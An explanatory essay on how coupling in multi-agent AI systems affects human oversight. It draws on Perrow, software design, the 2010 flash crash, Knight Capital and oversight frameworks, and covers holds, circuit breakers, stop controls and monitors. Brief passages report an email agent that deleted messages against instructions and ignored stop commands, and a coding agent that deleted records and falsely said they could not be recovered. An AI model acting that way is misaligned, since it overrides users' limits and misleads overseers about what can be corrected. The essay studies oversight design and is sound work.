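# Tight and loose coupling in AI systems and its effect on human oversight

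## What coupling is, and what a human overseer does

Coupling is how strongly and how quickly a change in one part of a system affects another. Tightly coupled parts have little delay, spare stock or alternative route between them. Loosely coupled parts have a delay, a buffer or a narrow interface between them, so one can change or fail without immediately affecting the rest. Safety researchers use the term for power stations and hospitals, and programmers use it for code. It has become relevant to artificial intelligence because developers now build systems out of several agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools such as databases, email or a payment service. When people supervise such a system, its coupling strongly affects what they can notice, how long they have to act and how many decisions they can review.

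Safety researchers and programmers do not mean quite the same thing by the word, and writers on AI borrow from both.

### Perrow's two dimensions

The safety meaning of coupling comes from Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001), an encyclopedia article on the theory, traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made the situation worse, and over half of the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone had not arrived about two hours into the accident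 and seen what the people already in the room had missed.

Perrow drew two dimensions from cases like this. One is interactive complexity, the extent to which parts affect one another in ways that operators did not plan and cannot readily see. It grows when parts are close together, one component serves several others, the process contains feedback loops, or instruments give only indirect information about the process. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage is complex in this sense, because a problem in one stage can cause trouble somewhere other than the next stage. Perrow calls the opposite condition linear.

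The second dimension is coupling, and a tightly coupled system has four main marks:

- the process cannot wait;
- the steps must come in a fixed order;
- only one method reaches the goal;
- there is little slack, meaning spare time, stock or capacity that absorbs a disturbance before it spreads.

Perrow adds that people can often find buffers and substitutes on the spot in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one they have only those the designers built in.

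The two dimensions vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what has happened, but they cannot isolate the failure from the other parts. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end, and work can usually pause while someone fixes it. A university has many unplanned interactions, but it can replace an absent teacher and delay or retract a bad decision. The nuclear plant is so complex that its operators cannot understand what is happening, and so tightly coupled that they have no time to work it out. Small failures will therefore now and then combine and spread before anyone has identified them. Perrow called such accidents "normal"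 because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are common.

Perrow claimed less for his theory than its reputation suggests. He placed industries on his chart by judgement, with no scale on either axis. He also counted few of the famous disasters as examples of his theory. He wrote that none of Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He considered ordinary component failures far more common than system accidents. A rival school, High Reliability Theory, holds that training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level can keep risky systems safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and, according to Perrow, found High Reliability Theory inadequate.

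What carries over best to AI is the observation that designers can move a system on the chart. Air traffic control was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow lanes put some distance between aircraft. The price is usually efficiency, since tight coupling often gives the cheapest operation and the highest throughput. (It also pulls decisions towards the centre while complexity calls for people on the spot, a dilemma for which Perrow saw no clear solution.)

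### Coupling between pieces of software

Ten years before Perrow's book, Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974) defined coupling differently, for programmers, in *Structured design*. They defined it as the strength of the association that a connection creates between one module and another, where a module is a named piece of a program that other pieces can call. Constantine had noticed that the programs easiest to write and change consisted of simple, independent modules. Stronger coupling makes it harder to understand or correct one module without reading the others, and it creates more paths along which a change or an error can spread.

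Two of the three things that determine the strength of a connection are how complicated or obscure the interface is and whether the connection refers to the module as a whole or to something inside it. Stevens and colleagues illustrate the latter with a module that fetches commands from a terminal and calls a second module to read each line. The line-reading module finds out which terminal to read by looking up an address stored inside the first module. If a programmer adds a third module that needs to read lines from a different terminal, it has to overwrite that address, and the first module then takes its commands from the wrong place. Passing the address to the line-reading module as an input on each call would avoid this problem.

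The remaining factor is what passes between the modules. Modules are coupled least when they exchange only data. They are coupled more tightly when one sends a flag that controls how the other does its work, and most tightly when one rewrites the other's code.

The worst offender in practice was the shared data area, which the authors call a common environment. It ties every module that uses it to every other one, whether or not their jobs have anything to do with each other. They put a number on this. Among M modules there are M(M − 1) ordered pairs, since A's dependence on B is a separate complication from B's dependence on A. If the shared area holds N items, the count of direct paths for changes and errors is

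N × M × (M − 1).

Three modules that share 25 variables therefore have 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 paths between them. The formula counts every path equally, including those that no error will take, so it measures how many paths a programmer would have to rule out, not how likely a failure is.

Time pressure hardly matters in *Structured design*. The programmer can study the program listing for as long as necessary, and the difficulty is seeing which parts depend on which others. Perrow's operator has to respond while the process keeps running.

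### Three kinds of dependence

The single word therefore covers at least three things, and a designer can tighten one while loosening another.

Dependence in time is about how soon one part must act after another. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, in its note on Perrow's book, takes tight coupling to mean that a process, once begun, must finish within a certain period. By that test, many health care organisations are complex but only hospitals are tightly coupled. Dependence in function is about whether one part can do its job without another, or with a substitute for it. This includes Perrow's fixed sequences and single methods, and the switches and flags described in the software literature. Parts share information when they rely on the same record, memory or source, so an error in it reaches all of them.

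In a hypothetical example, a company uses four agents to process invoices. The first reads each invoice and extracts the supplier, the amount and the bank account. The second matches the invoice to one of the company's orders. The third approves or rejects it, and the fourth pays approved invoices.

Suppose that approved invoices sit in a queue until the next morning. The system is then loosely coupled in time but more tightly coupled in function, because the paying agent can't act until an approval arrives, although a clerk could stand in for any of the four agents. Suppose also that all four agents consult one supplier file, which contains a wrong account number. The reading agent finds a smudged account number on the invoice and fills it in from the file. The matching agent compares the result with the same file and finds a match. The approving agent sees the match and approves the invoice,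 and the paying agent sends the money to the wrong account. The three apparent checks all rely on this one file. If the file holds five fields, the 1974 formula gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 paths among agents that may never exchange a message. The overnight delay helps only if someone uses it to check a source other than the file.

In the reverse design, payment follows approval within a second, but the matching agent works from the signed order and the approving agent works from the supplier's contract, each with its own copy of the account number. If one copy is wrong, the mismatch is visible, but nobody will read about it before the money has gone unless the designers made the system halt on a mismatch. When a system is described only as "loosely coupled", it helps to ask in which respect.

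### Monitoring and intervention

Human oversight has had a looser meaning than coupling. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that natural persons oversee high-risk AI systems, but people have interpreted oversight as very different activities. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people, with the goal of sufficiently reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight has two components, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring is the ongoing observation of the system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. Intervention is acting on a risk that monitoring reveals, by correcting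 an output, halting a process, escalating a case, or having the system retrained or redesigned. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until there is enough evidence to act. Monitoring can fail because the relevant cue is unavailable (hidden, late or scattered across systems), because the person doesn't notice it, or because they misread it, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with their instruments. To intervene, the overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that addresses the risk must still be possible.

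The three kinds of dependence affect different items in this list. Tight coupling in time mostly weakens the last one. A clerk may see the wrong account number, know what it means and have full authority to stop the payment, and still be too late. Shared information mostly weakens the first, because when four agents agree with one another, the overseer has no cue that something is wrong.

The framework distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look at results over days or weeks and change the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. A finance manager who notices a quarter's worth of odd payments and has the supplier file rebuilt is also doing oversight, but it helps only with future invoices. The framework is conceptual. The paper applies it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical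 diagnosis by filling in a template for each. This shows that people can use the framework, but it doesn't measure whether oversight improves. Another limitation, according to the paper, is that real-time oversight, its main subject, may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents.

An oversight point is a place in a system where a person can see or change what an AI component does. At an approval gate, often called a human "in the loop", the system waits for a person's consent before it acts. In the other arrangement, often called a human "on the loop", the system acts on its own while a person watches and may step in. In practice, the two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the clerk overseeing an invoice system goes to lunch, the system pays no invoices if it needs the clerk's approval, but pays all of them if the clerk only monitors it.

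Paul Scharre considers the consequences for weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He compares two hypothetical drones that hunt enemy radars with the same sensor and targeting software. One radios each target to a human controller and waits for approval, while the other strikes without asking. If the software begins to mistake friendly radars for hostile ones, the first drone's controller may allow one bad strike but can then refuse the rest. The second drone can keep striking until it runs out of ammunition. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before someone corrects it. A supervised drone's damage potential falls between those of the other two and depends on delays in the system and how quickly the supervisor reacts.

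His comparison also shows that a person can approve either a specific action or a general rule. An operator who fires a short-range homing missile at a known radar can consider that radar, including whether it stands in a town. An operator who launches a loitering weapon, which can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, can only judge whether attacking radars in that area is acceptable in general. Similarly, a manager who approves "all invoices under $500 from known suppliers" has judged a rule without looking at any invoice.

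### Perrow's scheme applied to AI

Scharre also drew on Perrow's theory in that CNAS report, arguing that people can manage unforeseen interactions without catastrophe when they have time between events and room to use their judgement, or even to bend the rules. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) extended the argument from weapons to AI in general, and Williams and Yampolskiy have since built a risk framework partly on the same theory.

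Maas, a legal scholar, argues that AI systems meet both of Perrow's conditions. They are opaque, so after a failure it may be unclear whether the fault lay in a sensor, the training data or a malicious input. Many are also tightly coupled and fast, especially in trading, cyberspace and combat, where errors are hard to detect and stop in time. He concludes that a human on the loop is not always viable, and that adding automatic safeguards can backfire because each one is another part that may fail unnoticed. He makes an important exception for algorithms that advise on prison sentences, because courts and officials act on the output at their own pace, and this slack gives people some chance to spot errors. Maas offers no measurements and calls his practical suggestions largely speculative, though the mechanism he describes seems right.

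Five years later, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed AI elsewhere on the chart. They judged the AI of the day to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They disagree with Maas mostly about where to draw the boundary of the system. He considered the markets and networks around the software, while they considered links between models. Their observation is also out of date, since the invoice agents are linked in the way they found rare.

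They added availability and incompleteness to Perrow's complexity and coupling, and named the result ACCI. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain and run a model, whereas few can build a reactor, so the possible points of failure are spread around the world. Incompleteness means that AI systems work only up to some level of accuracy and can do badly on unfamiliar inputs. The paper asks whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80% of the time. Incompleteness matters more for oversight because people who supervise AI must expect routine errors, whereas Perrow's operators were waiting for a rare coincidence of faults. Coupling then determines how far each error spreads.

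The essay gives weak evidence that AI is heading for normal accidents. It cites incidents such as children ordering toys through a voice assistant without their parents' knowledge, which do not involve several failures interacting in ways that are hard to understand. It also presents Chernobyl as proof that Perrow was right, though Perrow did not consider it a system accident.

Bianchi and colleagues point out that older machine translation ran through separate stages, where checks could catch an error before it moved on. A single neural network now does the whole job, which removes those places where a person could have looked. They also discuss a car that takes spoken instructions through a language model, and recommend reducing coupling with a confirmation screen where the driver approves an operation before the car performs it. This approval gate loosens the coupling in time because the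 car waits for an answer, but it doesn't address shared information. If the model has misheard the driver and the screen takes its wording from the model, the driver may approve a description that doesn't match what the car is about to do.

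## Time between an AI output and its effect

The car's confirmation screen and the overnight queue for invoices both put time between an AI system's output and its effect. The people who have to respond need time to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, and carry that response out. They can prevent all of the harm only if the delay before it is longer than these three steps take in total.

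Suppose the invoice agents start sending ten $200 payments a minute to the wrong accounts, and every payment leaves within a second of approval. A clerk notices after 15 minutes, then takes 10 more to trace the problem to the supplier file and 2 more to stop the paying agent. In those 27 minutes, 270 payments worth $54,000 have gone out. If each payment had been held for 30 minutes before release, the clerk would have stopped the agent three minutes before the first wrong payment was due to leave, and none would have gone out.

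Let r be the number of wrong payments a minute, v the value of each, and h the length of the hold. If noticing, understanding and acting take n, u and a minutes, the loss is

r × v × max(0, n + u + a − h).

A 20-minute hold is seven minutes too short and costs the company $14,000. The 30-minute hold has little margin. If the clerk is at lunch and takes 25 minutes to notice, the company again loses $14,000.

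The formula assumes that the clerk can notice the problem while the payments are still waiting, and that the stop also applies to payments already in the queue. If the first sign is a complaint from a supplier whose money never arrived, the hold delays both the payment and the complaint by 30 minutes, and the company loses as much as it would have without a hold. If the clerk only blocks new approvals, the queued payments will still go out on schedule.

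The clerk could also stop the system first and investigate afterwards. This removes the 10 minutes of understanding from the time before the stop and cuts the loss without a hold from $54,000 to $34,000, but some of the stops will be unnecessary.

### Scoring the chance to intervene

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists four factors that decide whether operators can intervene in time. An assessor first chooses a target, which is something the AI's output affects. The choice matters because the delay depends on the target. The approval record changes at once, the company's bank balance changes a second later, and an unpaid supplier's finances change perhaps weeks later. Here are the four scales, with plausible scores for the immediate-payment system when the target is the bank balance.

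| Factor | Scale | Invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay before a significant effect | Order of magnitude (seconds, minutes, hours, days) | Seconds |
| Observability | 0 (complete black box) to 5 (relevant inner workings trivially understandable) | 2 |
| Human attention | Hours or times a day, or the interval between checks if they are irregular | 32 one-minute checks a day |
| Correctability | 0 (impossible to correct) to 5 (trivial to correct) | 4 |

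Observability and attention mostly affect how long people take to notice and understand, and correctability affects how long they take to act. The factors also influence one another. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that operators of highly automated systems become less attentive, understand the system less well, and lose the skill to take over.

Most of these scores are debatable. The clerk can read each payment and approval but can't tell why an agent approved it, so the score is 2. An assessor who gives more weight to readable messages between agents might choose 4. The authors call a robot vacuum cleaner "only poorly observable" but give it a 3. They describe attention in hours a day but list it in their reference table as times a day, so the same clerk's score could be either 32 times a day or about half an hour a day.

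Correctability is harder to score. The clerk can switch off the paying agent and pay invoices by hand, which suggests a 4, but the bank may be unable to recover money already sent, which suggests a 1. Williams and Yampolskiy define correctability as high when operators can turn the AI off without disrupting the system. Yet they give a 2 to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016, even though they note that switching it off had no practical downside.

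The framework then combines coupling with the complexity of interactions to give the risk of a system accident.

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

One assessor might see four agents tied to a single supplier file, call the coupling high and the interactions moderate, and rate the risk high. Another might instead see four steps in a row, call the coupling medium and the interactions linear, and rate the risk low. The authors accept that the line between linear and complex is subjective, because a process that confuses a novice can look simple to an experienced operator. They also use three coarse categories for coupling because finer ones would be arbitrary, in their view, but elsewhere they ask for a score from 1 to 5.

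The other measures concern how bad an accident could be. To estimate the maximum damage, the assessor imagines a human adversary in control of the AI, who in this case could empty the company's account. A second table combines the system's energy level with its "knowledge gap", the difference between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it. The invoice agents have low energy and a high knowledge gap, so the table rates their potential damage as medium and reaching future generations. This result is odd for a payments office. Energy is a reasonable proxy for harm in a chemical plant but not in a system that moves money. Finally, the assessor grades the AI itself from 0 to 3 on autonomy, complexity of goals, potential to escape confinement, and resemblance to a human.

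Seven rules follow from the scores:

- If the delay is very short and observability or attention is poor, add an oversight component or a monitoring protocol, unless the effects are trivial.
- If correctability is low and the system can't go offline, maintain a backup that doesn't use AI.
- If the accident risk is medium or higher, reduce complexity around the AI and add centralised control.
- If the possible damage is high, add conventional safeguards and human oversight.
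- If bystanders or future people could suffer significant damage, set up an ethics committee.
- If any grade for the AI itself is 2 or more, take standard cybersecurity measures as if against a weak human adversary, educate staff about the hazards, and create an ethics board.
- If any grade is or may reach 3, isolate the system from networks, restrict interaction with it, and consult an ethics board and AI safety experts.

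The immediate-payment system triggers the rules on short delays and high damage. Whether it triggers the rule on accident risk depends on which of the two assessors fills in the table. That rule's remedy is centralisation, which Williams and Yampolskiy describe as reducing complexity but increasing coupling, so it improves one score and worsens the other. The shared supplier file, a form of central control, has this drawback.

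The framework works best as a checklist. It can show that a system needs more time, but it can't set the length of a hold, since 27 minutes and 30 minutes both count as "minutes". The paper applies it to the vacuum cleaner, Tay and HAL 9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but its own authors did all the scoring. It is not known whether independent assessors would agree with one another.

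### The flash crash and Knight Capital

The best records of people running out of time to intervene come from automated trading. The programs in the two cases discussed here followed fixed rules and were much simpler than today's AI agents, but investigators reconstructed the events almost second by second.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, major US share indices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by the staffs of the US futures regulator (the CFTC) and securities regulator (the SEC). At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had needed more than five hours to sell the first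 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale, which it ran partly by hand.

The volume target created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m., these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Buyers' standing orders fell to less than 1% of their morning level.

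At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Duffy (2010), who testified to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME Group. After trading resumed, the price rose more than 40 points in three minutes. CME Group (2010) said the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change and cancel orders. CME has an interest in praising its own mechanism, but the regulators' staffs also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. One event isn't enough to establish what prices would have done without the pause.

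Five seconds is too short for a person to diagnose a market crash. The pause seems to have worked because it interrupted the loop and other buyers were ready to return, so nobody had to find the fault. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices rose. An invoice system with a wrong account number would not recover this way, because it would go on paying the wrong account after the pause.

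Pauses had a worse effect on individual shares. Many trading firms' systems halted when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess whether the prices were data errors, how much the firm had lost, and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only some securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Many others stopped trading altogether. These firms normally supplied much of the market's standing offers to buy and sell. Without them, some orders were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny or for $100,000. Each firm's pause gave its own staff time to think but removed a trading partner that others depended on. By about 3 p.m. staff had checked their data and systems, firms had returned, and most prices were back to normal.

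Knight Capital had more time than that and still lost over $460 million in August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, the broker used a router that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that signaled to this function that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's activation flag. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

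When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept trading on customer orders that Knight had already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight's eventual loss was roughly $10 million per minute of that trading.

Knight had a chance to notice the problem early. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the account combined trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. The monitoring tool displayed no limits, raised no alarms, lagged when volume was high and couldn't block orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic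 control enforced it. By the end Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average rate, they would have passed the limit in about a second.

Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old function too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. This seems the most useful lesson for AI agents, because staff could have disconnected the router without knowing what was wrong with it. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

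### The email agent that kept deleting

Noticing a problem quickly and deciding correctly to intervene achieves little if the stop command doesn't take effect. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how a researcher at Meta let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she terminated the process by hand.

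Huang's account is second-hand and doesn't explain why the commands failed, but it shows the difference between sending an agent a message and controlling the process that runs it. A typed "stop" works only if the agent receives it, interprets it correctly and acts on it before its next deletion. Ending the process or withdrawing the agent's access to the mailbox works without the agent's cooperation. In the formula, the time to act was short for the control that worked and unlimited for the commands that failed. A designer can find out whether a stop button sends a message or controls the process by pressing it mid-task during a test.

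### Ways to add time, and their costs

Designers can lengthen the delay, reduce the harm done each minute, or make the harm reversible. The table applies five measures to the invoice example. It assumes that the company makes 50 payments a minute, 10 of them wrong, and that the response still takes 27 minutes unless the system stops itself.

| Measure | Hypothetical setting | Loss |
|---|---|---|
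| None | Payment within a second | $54,000 |
| Hold | 30 minutes before release | $0 |
| Staged release | Agents handle 5% of payments at first | $2,700 |
| Rate limit | 10 payments a minute in total | $10,800 |
| Circuit breaker | Halt after $10,000 to recently changed accounts | $10,000 |
| Rollback | Bank recovers half of the money | $27,000 |

A hold delays correct payments as well as wrong ones. A thirty-minute delay hardly matters to most suppliers, but it would make a share-trading system useless. Companies can reduce the delays by holding only large payments or those to new accounts, although errors in other payments then go through immediately. If a person must also release each payment, the delay grows with the reviewers' queue. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend a similar check for Tay, with a person reviewing each tweet before publication, but this would have removed much of the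 benefit of a chatbot that answers in seconds.

Staged release gives a new system a small share of the work and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. The organisation waits longer for the benefits and must run two arrangements at once. The $2,700 figure is also correct only if the first 5% of the work contains a proportionate share of the faulty cases. If it doesn't, the trial doesn't reveal the fault, and the full loss comes later. Knight installed its code in stages over several days, but the trading programme it was for only opened on 1 August, so the stages revealed little about how the code would behave in use. Having two versions on the servers also contributed to the problem.

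With a rate limit, the harm starts just as soon but accumulates more slowly. The limit works even if the clerk doesn't recognise an error, so it is useful against failures nobody has anticipated. In the example, though, the company needs five times as long to pay its invoices. A limit set well above normal traffic would cause almost no delay, but it only helps against a runaway system such as Knight's router, and it would not slow the ten wrong payments a minute in the example.

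Circuit breakers stop a process automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. Someone must know in advance what to measure, and must accept either false stops or missed failures, depending on the threshold. The length of the halt also matters. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a trade-press article, reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Exchanges now also use longer halts. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a move of more than 3.5% within an hour outside US trading hours pauses its S&P 500 futures for two minutes. Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% trigger a system with 15-minute halts across US stock markets. The MWCB Working Group reviewed that system and judged that it had calmed the market without causing harm. What happened to individual shares in 2010 is a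 reason for caution about AI systems with many separate breakers, because one agent's halt can deprive others of something they need.

Rollback can mean restoring an earlier version of the software or undoing what the software did. Knight tried to restore an earlier version and made matters worse, because the old state was also unsafe. After the flash crash, the exchanges agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades made at prices 60% or more away from their earlier level. This helped people who had sold shares for a penny, but firms had counted possible cancellation among the risks when deciding whether to keep trading. A firm that has bought from one party and sold to another is left with an unwanted position if the exchange cancels only one of the trades. CME Group asked for uniform standards, fixed in advance, for cancelling such trades.

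People overseeing an agent should not rely on its own report of whether its actions can be rolled back. Huang describes an investor whose coding agent, made by Replit, deleted 1,206 records of executives and wrongly told him that he couldn't recover them. Backups also cost money to store and test, and restoring a company's files won't reverse a payment or unsend an email.

### Correcting a process without ending it

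People may hesitate to use a stop control if it shuts down everything. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes controls that temporarily change an automated process, which then resumes. For example, the driver of a self-parking car can pause it while a group of small children passes, take over the steering for a while, or tell it to turn further from a particular tree, all without cancelling the parking or reprogramming the car.

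Herrmann extends this to decisions about individual cases. A manager could reject an AI system's stock order, change the quantity, or alter a threshold for that order alone. In more demanding interventions, people can test what a changed rule would do, apply it to certain future cases, or adjust several connected processes while watching for side effects. In one example, a plant operator ignores a warning to replace a pump, keeps a spare ready, and learns whether the warning was right.

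In the invoice system, the clerk could suspend payments to one supplier until the end of the day while the agents keep paying the others. A mistaken intervention would then do little harm, so the clerk can act on weaker evidence and therefore sooner. Herrmann argues that for this to work, the interface must let people see selected parts of the process, show them the possible steps, let them start, end and reverse an intervention easily, and make clear when the automation has resumed. He wants interventions to remain exceptional, since a system that needs constant correction should be replaced or reconfigured.

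Herrmann develops the idea from the literature and examples and doesn't measure whether it makes people faster or more accurate. He treats automatic resumption as a safeguard against forgetting to switch the system back on, but it can also restart the system before the problem is fixed. If nobody has corrected the supplier file by the end of the day, the agents will start paying the wrong account again.

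### Automated failure detection

Software can shorten the time it takes to notice an error. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by researchers from universities, companies and civil society groups, calls for automated monitors that follow an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or alert a person. The choice between halting and alerting makes a large difference. If the monitor detects the wrong payments after one minute and halts them itself, the company loses $2,000. If it alerts the clerk, who needs another 12 minutes to understand and act, the company loses $26,000.

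According to Partnership on AI, the case for such monitoring is strongest when the stakes are high, the actions are irreversible, and the agent has broad "affordances", such as a lasting memory or a free choice of tools. Financial transfers, deletions and sent messages all count as irreversible, so the invoice and email agents both meet that condition. Since no single control catches everything, Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps. Checks across several steps could catch a problem in a run of payments that each look normal. But a monitor that compares payments with the same supplier file the agents use will miss the wrong account number, however fast it runs.

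Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, which is already expensive, and that a poorly calibrated monitor either raises too many alarms for operators to handle or misses critical failures. At 50 payments a minute, a monitor that wrongly flagged only 1% of correct payments would raise a false alarm about every two minutes. If each one halted the system while the clerk investigated for 10 minutes, the company would pay only about a sixth as many invoices.

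## How errors spread under different agent architectures

By the time a person notices an error, other agents may already have built on it. How many depends largely on the architecture, meaning which agents pass work to which others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five common architectures. Following one mistake through all five is the easiest way to see how they differ.

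### Five arrangements

Suppose a company asks AI agents whether a supplier overcharged it last quarter. The contract sets a price of $12 a unit and the supplier charged $15, but an agent misreads the contract price as $21. If nobody corrects the mistake, the company drops a valid claim.

A single agent works through the contract, the invoices and the delivery notes in order, then writes a report. Each step depends on the ones before it, so if the agent misreads the price in the contract, the mistake affects everything that follows. The agent can catch it only by returning to the contract or by finding it odd that the supplier seems to have charged less than agreed. A person can follow the whole job in one trace (the record of the steps, messages and tool calls behind a result) and check the report before anyone acts on it.

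Independent agents each carry out the whole investigation without contact, and a program merges their reports. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, the program joined the reports without comparing them or taking a vote. No agent depends on another, so the one that read $21 can't mislead the other two, but they can't correct it either. A person who reads the merged report will see two answers of $12 and one of $21. Comparing the answers helps only if the agents make different mistakes, and three copies of the same model reading the same smudged scan may all report $21.

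An orchestrator is an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and collects their results. Here it gives the contract to one worker, the invoices to a second and the delivery notes to a third, compares their findings, and can send work back. It relies on the workers for facts, but it may question a contract price of $21 when the invoices show $15. A person who watches the orchestrator can see every assignment and result in one place. But if the orchestrator mistakenly tells all three workers that the price is $21, they have little reason to doubt it, because they rely on it for instructions.

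Peers exchange findings directly over several rounds until they agree, so each agent depends on all the others. Either of the other two agents can challenge the $21, but they may also adopt it. There is no obvious point at which a person could oversee the exchange, because the final answer may not show that the agents disagreed, and the number of one-way links grows quickly with the team, from six among three peers to 90 among ten.

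A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also send some messages directly to one another. The orchestrator or another worker can catch a mistake, but the mistake can also spread between workers before the orchestrator sees it. A person who watches only the orchestrator will miss the messages workers send one another.

### What the scaling study measured

Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations, each combining one model, one architecture and one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, fixing software bugs and command-line tasks. Anthropic retired one model before the last two benchmarks, so 10 of the 270 possible configurations were not run. Prompts and tools stayed the same throughout.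 A team of agents had the same total amount of computing as a single agent, so each member had less.

| | Single agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Peers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 44.3 |
| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Coordination failures | n/a | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 12.4% |

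The study defines trace-level error amplification as the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures between agents, and estimates it from the amount of text in the traces. The figure of 17.2 for independent agents therefore doesn't mean that they gave 17.2 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 to the orchestrator, which checks the workers' outputs before combining them, whereas the mistakes of independent agents go straight into the final output.

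This measure is hard to interpret. Independent agents score highest for work caused by coordination failures, yet the study recorded no such failures among them, because they don't coordinate. The study also uses a single value per architecture for all six benchmarks. The measure did not significantly predict success on its own (p = 0.658), although higher values were associated with worse results on tasks that a single agent already handled well.

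The differences are much smaller in ordinary error counts. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. On a separate measure, independent agents made only 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, while the three arrangements in which agents check one another made 22.7% fewer on average. Orchestrated teams were best at keeping track of facts established earlier, omitting needed context at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 11.2% for peers and 24.1% for independent agents. The hybrid, which had the most coordination failures, also accumulated more rounding error than a single agent did.

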